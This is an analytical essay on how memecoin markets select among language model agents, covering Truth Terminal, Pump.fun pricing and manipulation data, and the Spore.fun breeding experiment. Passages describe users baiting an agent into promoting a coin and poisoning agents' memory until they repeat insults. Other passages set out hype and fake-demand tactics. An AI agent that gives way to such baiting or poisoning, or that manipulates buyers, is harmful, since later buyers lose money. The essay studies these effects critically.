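# Which traits token markets reward in language model agents

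## What is selected, and who selects it?

A language model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as posting or trading, and carries them out through software tools. Since 2024, many people have tied such agents to crypto tokens, which are tradable units on a blockchain (the shared public ledger on which cryptocurrencies run). Some agents issue a token, while others promote one that a stranger made. Either way, the token's price can come to determine whether the agent can pay for its computing, whether a platform makes new agents out of it, and whether other developers copy it. The market then selects among agents somewhat as a breeder selects among animals. It is an open question which traits this selection favors. They may include skill, charm or deceit, but the price may also reflect things outside the agent, such as luck or the money behind its operator.

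The typical token here is a memecoin, which carries no claim on earnings or assets. Memecoins trade in a speculative attention market, where prices rise mainly because people notice an asset and expect others to buy it.

### Truth Terminal and GOAT

The best-known case began as an art project. In June 2024 Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, put a bot called Truth Terminal on the social network X. According to *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent Millionaire* (Lazar, 2024), it ran on Llama 70b, an open model from Meta that Ayrey had trained further on his own conversations with Anthropic's Claude Opus. The bot posted fart jokes, sexual come-ons and gloomy visions of the future. It kept returning to "memetic fitness", an idea's capacity to spread, and to a mock religion built around Goatse, an obscene image from the early web.

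The bot had only a few dozen followers before the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began to follow it and joke with it, according to Helm's profile in The Information. When Andreessen offered a grant, the bot replied with a list of requests, reproduced in Ettinger's *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become...*: a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for further training, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", and a stipend for its creator. Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin, a payment that Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* dates to 9 July 2024.

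Three months later, on 10 October, an anonymous account with few followers replied to one of the bot's posts with a link to a new memecoin, Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT (Walker, 2025, *An AI became a crypto millionaire. Now it's fighting to become a person*). Holders tagged the bot until it endorsed the coin, and they sent it tokens as gifts. CoinDesk's *As 'Sentient Memecoins' Become Latest Crypto Fad, GOAT Surges to $800M* (2024) puts GOAT's total value at $3 million on 11 October and nearly $800 million two weeks later. By Lazar's count, the bot held about 1.93 million tokens, enough to make it a millionaire on paper when the price reached 52 cents.

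Hu and Rong (2025) give a different account in *Spore in the Wild*, a study of an experiment that bred agents by token price. They write that Truth Terminal issued GOAT itself and that the coin peaked at $1 billion in December 2024, but both statements are wrong. Ayrey said at the time that neither he nor the bot had made the coin, and Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, credit an anonymous developer. CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* lists the creator's username on Pump.fun, the website that launched the coin. It is fair to have some doubt about who was behind that username, since Lazar notes that Ayrey had signalled in August that he meant to do something similar, but nothing suggests that the bot created the coin.

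CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus* records a high of $1.36 on 17 November 2024, which gives a market value of roughly $1.36 billion with about a billion tokens in circulation. McGrath (2024), in *Ew*, reported that the coin's value peaked at $1.3 billion in November and had fallen to $510 million by 19 December.

Buyers were paying at least partly because they believed a machine was acting alone. The mistaken belief that the bot had created the coin moved the price. DL News traces the mistake to a viral post on X, which announced that Andreessen's bot had "spawned" a crypto worth $150 million. By the end of that day the token had doubled. Lazar describes the reverse case, in which the price plunged when someone took a spelling mistake in a post as proof that a human was writing them.

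Ayrey told Walker that Truth Terminal cannot post without his input. If it drifts towards something dreadful, he prompts it for more candidate replies and tries to pick the one that best represents what the model "wants". Before approving the GOAT endorsement, he asked the model several times whether it endorsed or condemned the coin, and found that practically all of its replies were in favour. In 2024 he had told the public that he held the log-ins but did not post, and that he had deleted only two posts. The accounts differ on how much he intervenes, but both leave a human between the model and its public. In an interview with Agnew, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey admitted that he was unclear about where "the agent" was.

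*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an agent on a blockchain by five items: an identifier, the cryptographic keys it controls, its declared capabilities, a reference to the underlying model, and a level of autonomy, which may be assistive, semi-automatic or automatic. Truth Terminal is semi-automatic. The definition does not settle what deserves credit for the market's response. In October 2024 the market rewarded the combination of a model, an editor with good judgment about its jokes, and a billionaire's attention, and a single case cannot show how much each contributed.

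### Four things a price might reward

Competence means ability at tasks whose success one can check without relying on the audience's opinion. Trading is an example, since a wallet's balance, minus gifts, shows whether the trader made money. Truth Terminal's fortune is not evidence of such competence. A sceptic whom Ettinger quotes pointed out that people had given the bot its memecoins, and that none of the wealth came from investing Andreessen's bitcoin.

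Persuasion means using messages, true or false, to change what people believe or do. The exchange that ended in Andreessen's grant is a fair example. Ayrey gave another when he told Agnew that the model had talked him into acting on its behalf through sheer humour and "stickiness".

Hype generation leads people to expect that others will buy an asset, whatever it is worth. In late October 2024 somebody baited Truth Terminal into mentioning RUSSELL, a memecoin named after the Coinbase founder's dog. All readers could learn about RUSSELL from the post was that many other people were about to hear of it. CoinDesk reports that RUSSELL rose by more than 500% and then lost the entire gain. According to a trader's post that CoinDesk reproduced, one wallet bought RUSSELL about ninety seconds before the bot's post and sold about ninety seconds after it.

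Audience manipulation means influencing people by exploiting or bypassing their judgment, for example with falsehoods or faked popularity. The clearest example in this story came from humans. On 29 October 2024, hackers took over Ayrey's personal X account and advertised their own memecoin under his name, so anyone who bought it because of those posts was wrong about who had written them.

These categories overlap a good deal. Hype is usually a kind of persuasion. A truthful post that a coin is selling fast is hype without manipulation, but using a thousand fake accounts to cheer it on makes it manipulation as well. Competence can help with the rest, because an agent with a real trading record can boast about it truthfully. Joke writing counts as persuasion here, although people ordinarily call it a skill, because only the audience can judge whether a joke works.

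The story of the self-made robot millionaire was largely false, but it persuaded people and raised the token's price. Protos thinks that Ayrey and Andreessen knowingly played it up for laughs. The viral post may have misled readers by accident. A purchase moves the price by the same amount either way, so a false story can be profitable even when nobody meant to deceive.

### Lewontin's three conditions

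The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard conditions for when a pattern of winners and losers amounts to selection in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals in a population must differ from one another (variation), offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble the population at large (heredity), and individuals with different traits must leave different numbers of offspring (differential reproduction). Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so the conditions don't require genes. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston, 2025) applies much the same scheme of replication, variation and selection to the ideas that agents spread on X.

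Token-linked agents easily meet the first condition. They differ in persona, posting frequency, tools, memory, and system prompt (the standing instructions that shape an agent's behavior). But this variation is shallower than it looks, because many agents run on the same few language models and differ only in the text and settings around them.

Differential reproduction is harder to establish. An agent's fitness is the number of copies or descendants it leaves, which here depends on its token's price, and token prices vary enormously. But Lewontin's condition also requires differences in fitness to go with differences in traits. Suppose a thousand similar bots are posting similar jokes and a famous investor happens to notice one of them. That bot's token soars, developers copy the bot, and its quirks spread through the population although they did nothing to cause its success. Biologists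 call this drift. Truth Terminal, which had a few dozen followers before Andreessen noticed it, could be an example, but he may also have noticed it because it was funnier than the other bots. Deciding between these explanations would require data on many agents, including some that failed.

Heredity depends on how price reaches the next generation, and there are at least three routes.

### How price reaches the next generation

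The most literal route is programmed breeding, in which code makes the copies. Spore.fun, the experiment that Hu and Rong studied, let an agent reproduce once its token reached a fully diluted valuation (the price times the total number of tokens that can exist) of $500,000. A child receives its parent's code and settings file with random changes, for instance to posting frequency or prompt style, and Chaffer and colleagues add that holders of the parent's token vote on what the child should be like. The child then builds its memory from its own encounters online. Every agent in the experiment used the same language model, so the model's weights, the numbers that training fixes and that hold most of its abilities, could not differ between family lines. Breeding of this sort can therefore change an agent's manner and habits but cannot improve the underlying model.

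Token income instead affects which agents survive. Each agent in Hu and Rong's study rents computing with money from its token treasury and stops running if it cannot pay. No agent is copied, so a survivor keeps its prompt, settings, code, memory and followers. It also keeps its weights until the operator switches it to a newer model, which can happen without any change to the token. This meets only half of Lewontin's standard, because it removes some agents and changes the mix of those still running, but adds nothing new to the population unless the survivors also change or multiply.

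An agent's income also tracks its token's price only loosely. Walker found Truth Terminal still posting in October 2025, with nearly 250,000 followers and a non-profit being set up to hold its assets, although its best-known coin had fallen in value from over $1 billion to about $80 million. A short spike can pay for years of computing if someone sells near the top. An operator's savings or a patron's money can also keep an agent running regardless of its token's price. Andreessen's $50,000, for example, arrived before there was a token.

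The last route is imitation by other people. Within a week of GOAT's launch, traders were trying out derivative bots and tokens, according to *GOAT Memecoin Soars Above $300 Million Valuation* (Squiffs, 2024). Eight days after that, *Solana soars 19% thanks to an AI memecoin frenzy* (McGrath, 2024) put the value of all AI memecoins at more than $2 billion. An imitator can copy whatever is visible or downloadable: the persona, the style of joke, the launch plan, open-source code, and the system prompt if someone has published it. Imitators usually can't copy an agent's memory or weights. This mattered for Truth Terminal because its personality came from weights trained on what Agnew puts at about 500 megabytes of text, so imitators without those weights could copy its style but not the model that produced it.

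Copiers also rely on a theory of why the original sold, and that theory may be wrong. Something like this seems to have happened with Truth Terminal, which much of the public wrongly believed had launched its own coin. Hu and Rong, who believed it too, describe the next wave of agent software as building on that success, and the agents in their experiment do launch their own coins.

Imitation probably produces far more new agents than programmed breeding does. It is also the hardest route to study, because blockchains record token purchases but not who got an idea from whom.

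### Cheap agents, scarce attention

Ayrey built Truth Terminal by hand. Later developers could start from ElizaOS, an open-source framework that gives an agent memory, a crypto wallet and a connection to social media, so the developer mainly has to describe a character. Virtuals, a launch platform, creates an agent and its token together. In December 2024, Chaffer and colleagues watched Luna, a Virtuals agent, and other agents chat about AI governance on X. Hu and Rong mention thousands of agents on a single listing site.

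When a new agent costs almost nothing, the bottleneck is buyers' attention rather than variation among agents. Shared frameworks also shift the differences between agents toward prompts and personas, because much of the underlying code is the same.

The amount of money at stake in late 2026 is hard to estimate. In their May 2026 survey, Xia and colleagues still relied on an estimate of $8.6 billion for December 2024, during the boom and only weeks after GOAT peaked. CoinMarketCap and CoinGecko have since listed GOAT at $18.9 million and $14.1 million, about 99% below its high. GOAT is only one coin, but the whole market is probably also worth much less than $8.6 billion now.

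## What does a memecoin's price measure?

Pump.fun, the website where GOAT began, lets anyone create a token on the Solana blockchain within seconds for a few dollars. *Manufactured Authenticity* (Long and Huang, 2026) reports more than 11.9 million launches there by mid-2025. These tokens all trade under the same kind of formula, and the blockchain records every trade, so researchers can see in unusual detail what a price responds to. Most of the tokens have no agent behind them. Their history shows what kind of market an agent enters, but researchers can only infer from it what that market would reward in an agent.

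### How Pump.fun sets a price

On most exchanges a buyer needs a seller, but on Pump.fun a buyer trades with a program on the blockchain, which computes the price from a fixed formula called the bonding curve. The price rises as buyers pay in SOL, Solana's own currency, and falls as holders sell their tokens back. Marino, Naviglio and colleagues (2026) explain the calculation in *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens*.

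The program tracks an amount of SOL, x, and a number of tokens, y. Every trade must leave their product unchanged:

xy = k

The price of one token is x/y. At launch x is 30 SOL and y is 1.073 billion tokens, so k is about 32.2 billion and a token costs about 0.000000028 SOL. The 30 SOL are virtual, meaning that nobody has deposited them. The formula includes them so that the price starts above zero. About 280 million of the tokens in y are virtual too. Of the one billion real tokens, 793 million are for sale on the curve, and the program holds back the other 207 million.

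If the first buyer pays 1 SOL, x rises to 31 and y must fall to k/31, which is 1,038.4 million, so the buyer receives the difference of 34.6 million tokens. Somebody who pays 1 SOL when x is 114 receives only 2.5 million. Both figures leave out a trading fee of 1.25%. Since y equals k/x, the price equals x²/k, so doubling x quadruples the price. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) concludes that the curve mechanically penalizes late buyers, whatever the coin is.

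When x reaches 115, the token graduates. By then buyers have paid in 85 real SOL, about $17,000 at the $200 per SOL that Marino and colleagues use, and have bought all 793 million tokens on the curve. The price has risen by a factor of (115/30)², or 14.7. The program moves the 85 SOL and the 207 million reserved tokens into an ordinary exchange pool, which opens at the curve's final price. Marino and colleagues put the token's total value at graduation at about $69,000. Spore.fun let an agent reproduce at $500,000, roughly seven times as much.

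The price on this curve therefore measures only how much money the curve holds, not how many people paid or why. If 850 people each put in 0.1 SOL, the price rises exactly as much as if one wallet had put in 85 SOL. Buyers can also reverse their trades. A wallet that spends 10 SOL at launch raises the price by 78%, but if nobody else trades in the meantime, it can sell everything back and lose only the fees.

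### Who graduates

Marino and colleagues collected all 655,770 tokens that Pump.fun users created in September 2025, from 243,123 creator addresses. Of these, 4,338 graduated, or 0.66%, although the paper gives this as 0.63%. Half of the graduates graduated within 4.4 minutes of creation, and half needed no more than about 457 trades.

They also worked out how likely graduation would have to be for a simple bet to pay. A buyer enters when x has reached some level, which the paper calls vSol, holds until graduation, and loses everything if the token never graduates. Success multiplies the buyer's money by (115/vSol)². The bet breaks even when the chance of success is the inverse of that, (vSol/115)². At launch this comes to 6.8%, about ten times the actual rate. The gap narrows further up the curve but does not close:

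| SOL in the curve (30 of it virtual) | Chance needed to break even | All tokens | At least 30% of trades made through the website | Traded early by a top-100 wallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 18.9% | 10.0% | 11.2% | 10.4% |
| 80 | 48.4% | 35.4% | 43.6% | 42.7% |
| 100 | 75.6% | 63.8% | 74.8% | 74.1% |

The fourth column is a rough measure of human interest. Marino and colleagues counted a trade as bot-like if it went straight to the contract instead of through the Pump.fun website. Tokens with more trades through the website graduated more often at every level, which is some evidence that attracting ordinary users helps a token graduate.

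The last column covers tokens that at least one of the hundred most profitable wallets from the first half of the month had traded. Having been traded by one of these wallets makes little difference at 50 SOL and a moderate difference later. But a wallet's profit doesn't necessarily mean its owner is a good judge of coins. The most profitable wallet in the whole month made 1,793 sales and no purchases, so it was probably cashing out tokens that other wallets had bought.

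The strongest predictor of graduation was how few trades a token needed to reach a given level. Tokens that got to 80 SOL in a few dozen trades graduated far more often than tokens that took hundreds. The pattern held when the researchers dropped tokens with fewer than ten trades, so creators who buy up the whole curve at once do not fully explain it. The results for creators with a good record are weaker. Tokens from the ten best creators beat the break-even line late in the curve, but the hundred best had only 51 tokens that reached 100 SOL, and the researchers concluded that a creator's identity adds nothing to the prediction.

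Creators also have a reason to sell before graduation. Someone selling 100 million tokens would receive about 30.3 SOL from the curve just before graduation, but about 27.7 SOL from the new pool just after it. The price is the same, but the new pool lacks the virtual reserves that cushioned large sales. Marino and colleagues found that, of 184,282 tokens with at least 30 trades, 92% had at least one sudden fall, defined as a drop in one trade of more than four times the token's usual variation. They suspect that creators and other early holders caused these falls. The test picks up any unusually large sale, whoever makes it, so it is better evidence that abrupt selling is normal on Pump.fun than that 92% of these tokens were schemes.

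### Why published graduation rates disagree

In July 2026 Arati Kamat, an independent researcher, reported that 0.198% of 832,941 Pump.fun launches graduated within 24 hours. Exchange blogs and news sites repeated the number in many languages. Kamat withdrew it in September, and *What Auditing 832,941 Pump.fun Launches Taught Me About Memecoin "Success"* (Kamat, 2026) explains why.

The problem came from the data collection program, which checked a list of the fifty newest coins once a minute instead of reading the blockchain's full history. When newer launches pushed a coin off the list, the program received no further data on it. It recorded a graduation only if the coin reappeared on the list with a marker showing that its curve was complete. If that didn't happen within 24 hours, the program recorded a "timeout", which readers took to mean failure.

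*Auditing Collector-Generated Graduation Labels on Pump.fun* (Kamat, 2026) covers 749,816 launches between 12 May and 10 June 2026. The program labelled 1,597 of them, or 0.21%, as graduated. Kamat checked 43 coins that had vanished from the list before the program recorded their graduation. Of these, 42 were last seen near the bottom of the list, as one would expect if newer coins had pushed them off. An unknown number of others must have graduated and never reappeared, so 0.21% is best read as a minimum.

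Other published graduation rates differ for other reasons. *The Memecoin Phenomenon* (Mancino, 2025) divided each day's graduations by that day's launches during the boom at the end of 2024. *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad* (Gafarov, 2026) recorded 200,443 launches over 88 hours in September 2026, but calculated the rate only for the 154,045 with a complete record. Nearly all the excluded launches had no visible purchases, even by the creator.

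| Study | Period | Share graduating | What the study counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancino | October–December 2024 | Below 2% even on the best day | Daily graduations over daily launches |
| Marino and colleagues | September 2025 | 0.66% | Graduations among the month's new tokens |
| Kamat | May–June 2026 | 0.21% | Graduations that the collector happened to see |
| Gafarov | Late September 2026 | 2.8% | Graduations among launches with a complete record |

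If none of the launches that Gafarov excluded graduated, the rate over all launches would be about 2.2%. That is still more than three times the September 2025 figure, and both studies took their data directly from the blockchain, so the market may have changed. The four figures don't support a trend line, but across them roughly 97 to 99 of every 100 launches fail to graduate.

### Price without fundamentals

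Economists usually explain a price by what the asset will pay its owner. A memecoin pays nothing, so Marino and colleagues use a comparison from chapter 12 of John Maynard Keynes's *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). Keynes imagined a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choices come closest to the average choice. A reader who wants to win ignores her own taste and picks the faces she expects other readers to pick. The other readers are doing the same, so she has to guess which faces they expect others to pick.

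Keynes was writing about the stock market, where an investor who thinks the crowd has undervalued a company can hold its shares and collect dividends. A memecoin holder's only return is what a later buyer pays. A trader therefore has no financial reason to buy the token of an agent she considers brilliant but expects others to ignore, yet she can profit from one she considers a fraud if it is about to go viral and she sells in time.

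For selection, this means that an agent's trait affects the price only through how buyers expect other buyers to react to it. Competence affects the price if people expect it to attract a crowd, and the same is true of a good joke, an obscene picture or a rumor.

An agent's traits still matter in this contest, because the guesses have to converge on something, and a coin that everybody has noticed is a safer guess than one of ten thousand lookalikes. Truth Terminal's mock religion was strange enough to be memorable, and Andreessen's interest was news, so a buyer of GOAT could be fairly sure that other traders had heard of it. Among coins that are equally easy to notice, Keynes's account gives no reason for one to win, and small early accidents may decide which one does.

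### Does attention move the price?

Promoters act as if a memecoin's price depends on attention. In *MemeChain* (2026), a dataset of about 35,000 memecoin projects, 81% link to a Telegram channel and 69% to an X account. Because Telegram channels are so common, having one does little to distinguish a coin.

Kamat's audit tested whether such links are associated with success on Pump.fun, where fewer creators may include them. In the first fifteen days of the data, the odds that the collector recorded a graduation were 7.5 times as high for coins with a Telegram link as for coins without one, after adjustment for other launch features. For a link to X the ratio was 1.4, and a website made no difference. The statistical model separated graduates from other coins quite well in that period, but when Kamat applied it unchanged to the next fourteen days, it did no better than chance.

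Either the market had changed within weeks or the collector had begun to miss different coins, and Kamat's data are not enough to determine which. A change in the market would matter for selection. If a cue that raises a token's price in May has no effect in June, then selection by token price favors different traits from month to month, and the traits shared by one month's winners may be useless to their descendants.

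*Don't You Know, Pump it Up! Investigating Cryptocurrency Manipulation in Telegram-Driven Activity* (2026) matched public Telegram messages with market data and found that unusual bursts of talk about a coin can coincide with trading that looks like a pump-and-dump, a scheme in which a group drives up a price and sells to the buyers it has attracted. In those cases attention and price move together, but organizers may have arranged both. Truth Terminal's post about RUSSELL is a cleaner case because the post clearly came before the price jumped, but it is only one case, and one wallet had bought just before the post.

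Trading a coin also draws attention to it. According to *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading*, every trade on Pump.fun moves the coin's name to the front page and makes it jiggle, so a purchase makes the coin more visible. Tracking sites such as GMGN rank the wallets of well-known traders and offer tools that copy their trades automatically. Long and Huang add that the manuals of popular trading bots recommend filtering coins by the number of replies and holders. Some buyers are bots that react to these counts, and an agent can attract them without persuading anyone.

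Those counts are easy to produce. Long and Huang studied 996,834 tokens from 50,895 wallets, each of which had launched at least fifteen. They scored the descriptions for stock promotional phrases, such as "Introducing..." or "decentralized ecosystem". Tokens with more of this language drew more replies, but their ownership was no more widely spread. The replies may have come from bots or from people who didn't buy. Either way, the number of replies was a poor guide to how many people had bought the token. The Pump.fun page also doesn't show whether the creator has launched hundreds of earlier tokens, or whether one person controls the wallets that bought first.

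The score measures wording and does not show whether a language model wrote the text. The sample consists of serial launchers, so it does not represent creators with a single coin that they care about. The finding is still a problem for language model agents, because fluent promotional copy is one of the easiest things for them to produce, and here such copy drew engagement without broadening ownership.

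### Faked growth

A price can also rise because somebody is faking demand. Mongardini and Mei (2025), in *A Midsummer Meme's Dream*, gathered 34,988 memecoins from several blockchains in October 2024 and followed their prices for three months. Of the roughly 20,000 with usable data, 707 more than doubled in price, and 82.6% of those showed signs of manipulation.

That number combines strong and weak evidence. The researchers found wash trading, in which people trade with themselves to simulate activity, in 282 of the winners. They looked for days on which trading volume jumped more than sixfold while the price barely moved, and then checked, for instance, whether the same traders had bought and sold nearly equal amounts. In 40 winners, they found small purchases that had multiplied the price in a nearly empty pool. Eleven coins had both, so 311 coins, or 44%, show direct evidence of faked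 growth. The other 273 are in the total only because of warning signs, most often that ten holders owned more than 30% of the supply, which makes manipulation easy but does not prove that it happened.

The trick with nearly empty pools works because of the same rule, xy = k. Suppose a pool holds 1 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) and 1,000 tokens, so that a token costs 0.001 ETH. If somebody buys 500 tokens, 500 remain, and the pool must then hold 2 ETH, because 2 × 500 = 1,000. The purchase costs 1 ETH and quadruples the price. (In the paper's version of this example, the buyer pays only 0.5 ETH, which would break the rule.) The median event of this kind involved $54, and half of the events raised the price by more than 500%.

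A token's valuation is calculated from its latest price, so these purchases inflate the valuation as much as the price. Of the 47 coins in the dataset nominally worth more than $1 billion, more than half had less than $1,000 in their pools. Any rule that rewards an agent when its token's valuation passes a threshold, as Spore.fun's did, has the same weakness unless it also checks how much money is in the token's pool.

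Mongardini and Mei also found 60 winners that later went through a pump-and-dump, and 37 of these had shown faked growth beforehand. This fits a plan in which promoters first fake interest in a coin and later sell to the people who believed it. Wash trading occurred a median of 85 days after a coin's creation and the thin-pool purchases a median of 209 days after, so a token that survives its first few minutes on a launch site can still be manipulated.

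The study cannot show whether the market selects for faked growth, because it tested only the winners and a small group of coins that listing sites had removed, not the thousands that stagnated or fell. If 44% of those thousands also had faked growth, then faking gave no advantage. The study does establish that a high return is poor evidence of real demand.

### What a contest of minutes can reward

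The median time to graduation is 4.4 minutes, which is too short for an agent to demonstrate an ability that takes days to observe. A trading agent needs weeks of results before anyone can tell skill from luck. A post saying that others are buying can attract buyers within a minute or two, as happened with RUSSELL. Hype can therefore influence graduation, the first and harshest filter a token faces, while competence has almost no chance to.

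But an agent can earn a reputation before its coin launches. Truth Terminal had been posting for nearly four months when GOAT appeared, and the coin's price then kept rising for weeks. Buyers can factor an agent's reputation into the price, and in principle that reputation could be for real ability. This is probably the best way for competence to affect a launch, but it depends on buyers knowing the agent's record, believing it and expecting others to care.

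The larger problem is that a token's success tracks how much of it the creator buys. In Gafarov's data, creators bought some of their own token at the moment of creation in 95% of the launches with a complete record. The size of that purchase was the best single predictor of whether the curve would ever hold 20 SOL of real money, enough to nearly triple the starting price. In a random pair of tokens where only one reached 20 SOL, that token had the larger creator purchase about 82% of the time.

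Some of this is arithmetic, since a creator who puts in 20 SOL reaches the mark alone. Gafarov looked separately at tokens that were still below 20 SOL after a minute, and the creator's first purchase was a weak predictor of which ones reached it later. The creator's capital raises the price directly, but there is much less evidence that it attracts other buyers.

Coordination among buyers has a similar effect. Gafarov identified a group of 126 wallets that bought into about 5% of all launches, typically within seconds of a token's creation (traders call such fast buyers snipers). Of the tokens the group bought, 53% reached 20 SOL, compared with 21% of similar tokens it didn't buy. The group's tokens graduated hardly more often (7.9% against 7.3%), although the gap was larger among tokens from the same creators (5.1% against 1.9%). Gafarov thinks the group pushes up the price of tokens that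 already look active and sells before they go much further. The group almost never had a visible link to the tokens' creators. An agent's token could therefore triple in price because strangers' software bought it for reasons unrelated to anything the agent wrote.

Later buyers lose money to coordinated groups. In tokens where Gafarov identified such a group, those who bought after the first minute together put in 2.3 SOL more per token than they took out. A simulated trader who followed the groups as soon as they became detectable lost money under all 32 sets of assumptions.

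These findings affect how to read the strongest result in Marino and colleagues, that tokens do best when they fill their curve in few trades. The paper suggests that fast early demand reflects conviction and a community forming quickly. That may be true of some tokens, but filling the curve in few trades takes large trades, and newly persuaded fans would be more likely to make many small ones. A creator with capital, or a few traders acting together, would produce the pattern that predicts success. Tokens with more trades through the website also do better, which suggests that ordinary buyers matter, but this effect is smaller.

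A token's creator can also earn money from trading fees. During the curve phase, Pump.fun gives the creator 0.3% of every trade, whether the price is rising or falling. A million dollars of trading therefore earns the creator $3,000, even if the token ends the day worthless. For an agent that depends on these fees, the market rewards trading volume, and an agent that keeps people trading can outlast one whose holders are content to wait.

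If two agents have identical prompts but only one operator spends $2,000 on its agent's token at launch, that token starts at a price 78% higher than the other. The agent then looks fitter and is more likely to be imitated, although imitators cannot copy its operator's money.

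## What happened when agents were bred by token price?

Spore.fun is the only known experiment in which a memecoin's price determined which language model agents reproduced. Marvin Tong, the founder of the computing company Phala, launched it with colleagues in late December 2024. Hu and Rong date the public launch to 25 December and the founding agent's token, SPORE, to the next day. Trading must have started slightly earlier, because on 27 December Amaral (2024), in *3 New Cryptos Launched This Week to Keep an Eye On*, described SPORE as four and a half days old and reported that it had more than 10,000 holders.

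Tong (2024), in *A self-replicating AI, will Spore.fun be the next Alpha?*, argued that an agent that makes money must have strong "DNA", meaning that its strategies and decisions work. In this theory, if only such agents reproduce, with random changes, each generation should be more capable than the last. Tong hoped this would speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence. The Pump.fun evidence already makes the first claim doubtful, since a token's price can rise for reasons outside the agent.

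### The rules

Each agent ran inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or change. When launched, it created a token on Pump.fun, opened an X account and began posting. According to the crypto writer 0xjs, it also bought 10.1% of its token's supply, kept 10%, and gave the rest to ai16z, an investment collective linked to the ElizaOS framework on which the agents ran.

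When the token's fully diluted valuation reached $500,000, the agent sold 10 SOL worth of its tokens to pay for a child. The child bought 15.1% of its own supply and gave 5% to its parent. On the bonding curve that Marino and colleagues describe, that purchase would cost about 4.9 SOL before fees and raise the starting price by 35%. Each parent therefore paid for some of the initial demand for its child's token.

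Failing agents shut down, but accounts differ on what counted as failure. Hu and Rong describe a deadline for reaching $500,000, with fourteen days as their example, after which any leftover money went to a common treasury. Chaffer and colleagues write that an agent died when its valuation fell below a certain level and that its assets went to its parent. The deadline would favor agents whose price spiked early, even if only once, while the minimum valuation would favor agents that kept their price up.

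Random mutation could alter an agent's posting frequency, its prompt style, and the thresholds it used to manage the money available for trading its token. The first of the project's ten rules was "AI must be created only by AI", yet holders of the parent's token could vote on each child by depositing tokens. Phala worried that somebody could deposit a large amount just before the deadline, swing the result and withdraw, and it planned to encrypt the votes until the count. Even without such tricks, this kind of system gives the most influence to people with a lot of money in the parent, who have an interest in children whose tokens will sell. So some of the variation came from investors' choices rather than chance.

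### Thirteen offspring and one survivor

SPORE rose quickly. Six days into the experiment, 0xjs put its total value at $40 million and called it mainly a hype token. CoinMarketCap's *Spore.fun price* records a high of 8.1 cents on 1 January 2025, or about $81 million for a billion tokens.

The founder had two children, Adam and Eve. Six agents followed in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025 all thirteen offspring were dead. The founder was still running, with a token worth $1.1 million in total and $114,072 in its wallet.

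The founder probably had less money to spend than its wallet balance suggests. It was supposed to keep a tenth of its own token supply, which was worth $110,000 when the whole supply was valued at $1.1 million, so most of the balance was probably SPORE. Selling that much at once would have pushed the price down sharply. In late November 2026, CoinMarketCap valued the whole supply at about $61,600, roughly an eighth of what an agent had needed to reproduce, and reported seven cents of trading in a day. The token had set a record low on 21 November. The founder's tenth would now be worth about $6,000 on paper, though the price doesn't show whether the founder is still running.

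The offspring did surprisingly well at first. Generations two, three and four must each have contained at least one parent, so at least three of the thirteen offspring reached $500,000. Only about 1 to 3% of ordinary Pump.fun tokens graduate, which happens at around $69,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the developers' software discarded some launches before they could count as births and the first children arrived during a boom. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest the offspring inherited some advantage.

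The most likely advantage is fame. Traders who had missed SPORE knew that Adam and Eve came from the same experiment, and an agent can benefit from that without good settings. Children inherit fame much as they inherit traits, so a family can prosper for several generations even if none of its members is better at anything.

Tong had expected each generation to be stronger, but the founder outlived all its descendants. This is weak evidence that the descendants were worse agents, since they launched later, when the memecoin market was falling. Fading novelty and falling prices would both have made births rarer, and their effects cannot be distinguished in the record from those of a decline in the agents themselves.

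### What the developers had not planned

Hu and Rong drew on blockchain records, two hour-long interviews with core developers, and 17,214 posts (946 originals and 16,268 replies) from January to April 2025. The founder agent wrote all the posts, so they are a good record of how one agent talked but cannot show how the writing changed from parent to child.

One developer recalled a market "so hot" that speculators made large purchases of Adam's and Eve's tokens almost as soon as the tokens existed. Buyers could hardly have been judging the new agents' posts, because there were few or none. Hu and Rong conclude that hype was a stronger "fitness gradient" than any trait coded into the agents. The timing supports this conclusion for the first hours. But a selection gradient is how much fitness changes when one trait changes and the others stay fixed, and nobody estimated one for Spore.fun.

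Snipers were a more serious problem. Their bots watched the experiment's public wallets and bought up a child's cheapest tokens as soon as the child launched. Hu and Rong write that this wiped out "Generation 1". That can't be literally true, because the founder was still alive in May, but they may mean the first attempts to launch children.

The developers responded with two patches. The first patch spread the money over seven candidate launches and kept the one that snipers had touched least. Ordinary users complained of a "pre-announced rug", trader slang for insiders abandoning a token after others have bought it. The second patch made the agent create candidates one at a time, drop any whose early buying looked suspicious, and publish a token's address only once its buying looked natural.

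Hu and Rong compare this contest to the coevolution of predators and prey. The snipers may well have been adapting, but people wrote the agents' defenses, and none arose by mutation. The patches also changed the selection, because a launch now had to pass the developers' test for natural demand before its price counted. Hu and Rong recognize the difficulty and ask whether the agents were really living in the wild or in "a heavily curated, albeit dangerous, digital terrarium".

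Users also found a way to change the agents through their memory, the only part that outsiders could directly alter. Each agent stored its past conversations and drew on them when it wrote new posts. Hostile users repeated an insult until it filled an agent's memory and the agent began to repeat it too, which Hu and Rong call memory poisoning. The users who talked to an agent most therefore partly shaped its public character, which buyers might reward or punish. An agent's child did not inherit these memories, so any character acquired this way ended with the agent unless somebody wrote it into the child's settings.

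### Adam and Eve

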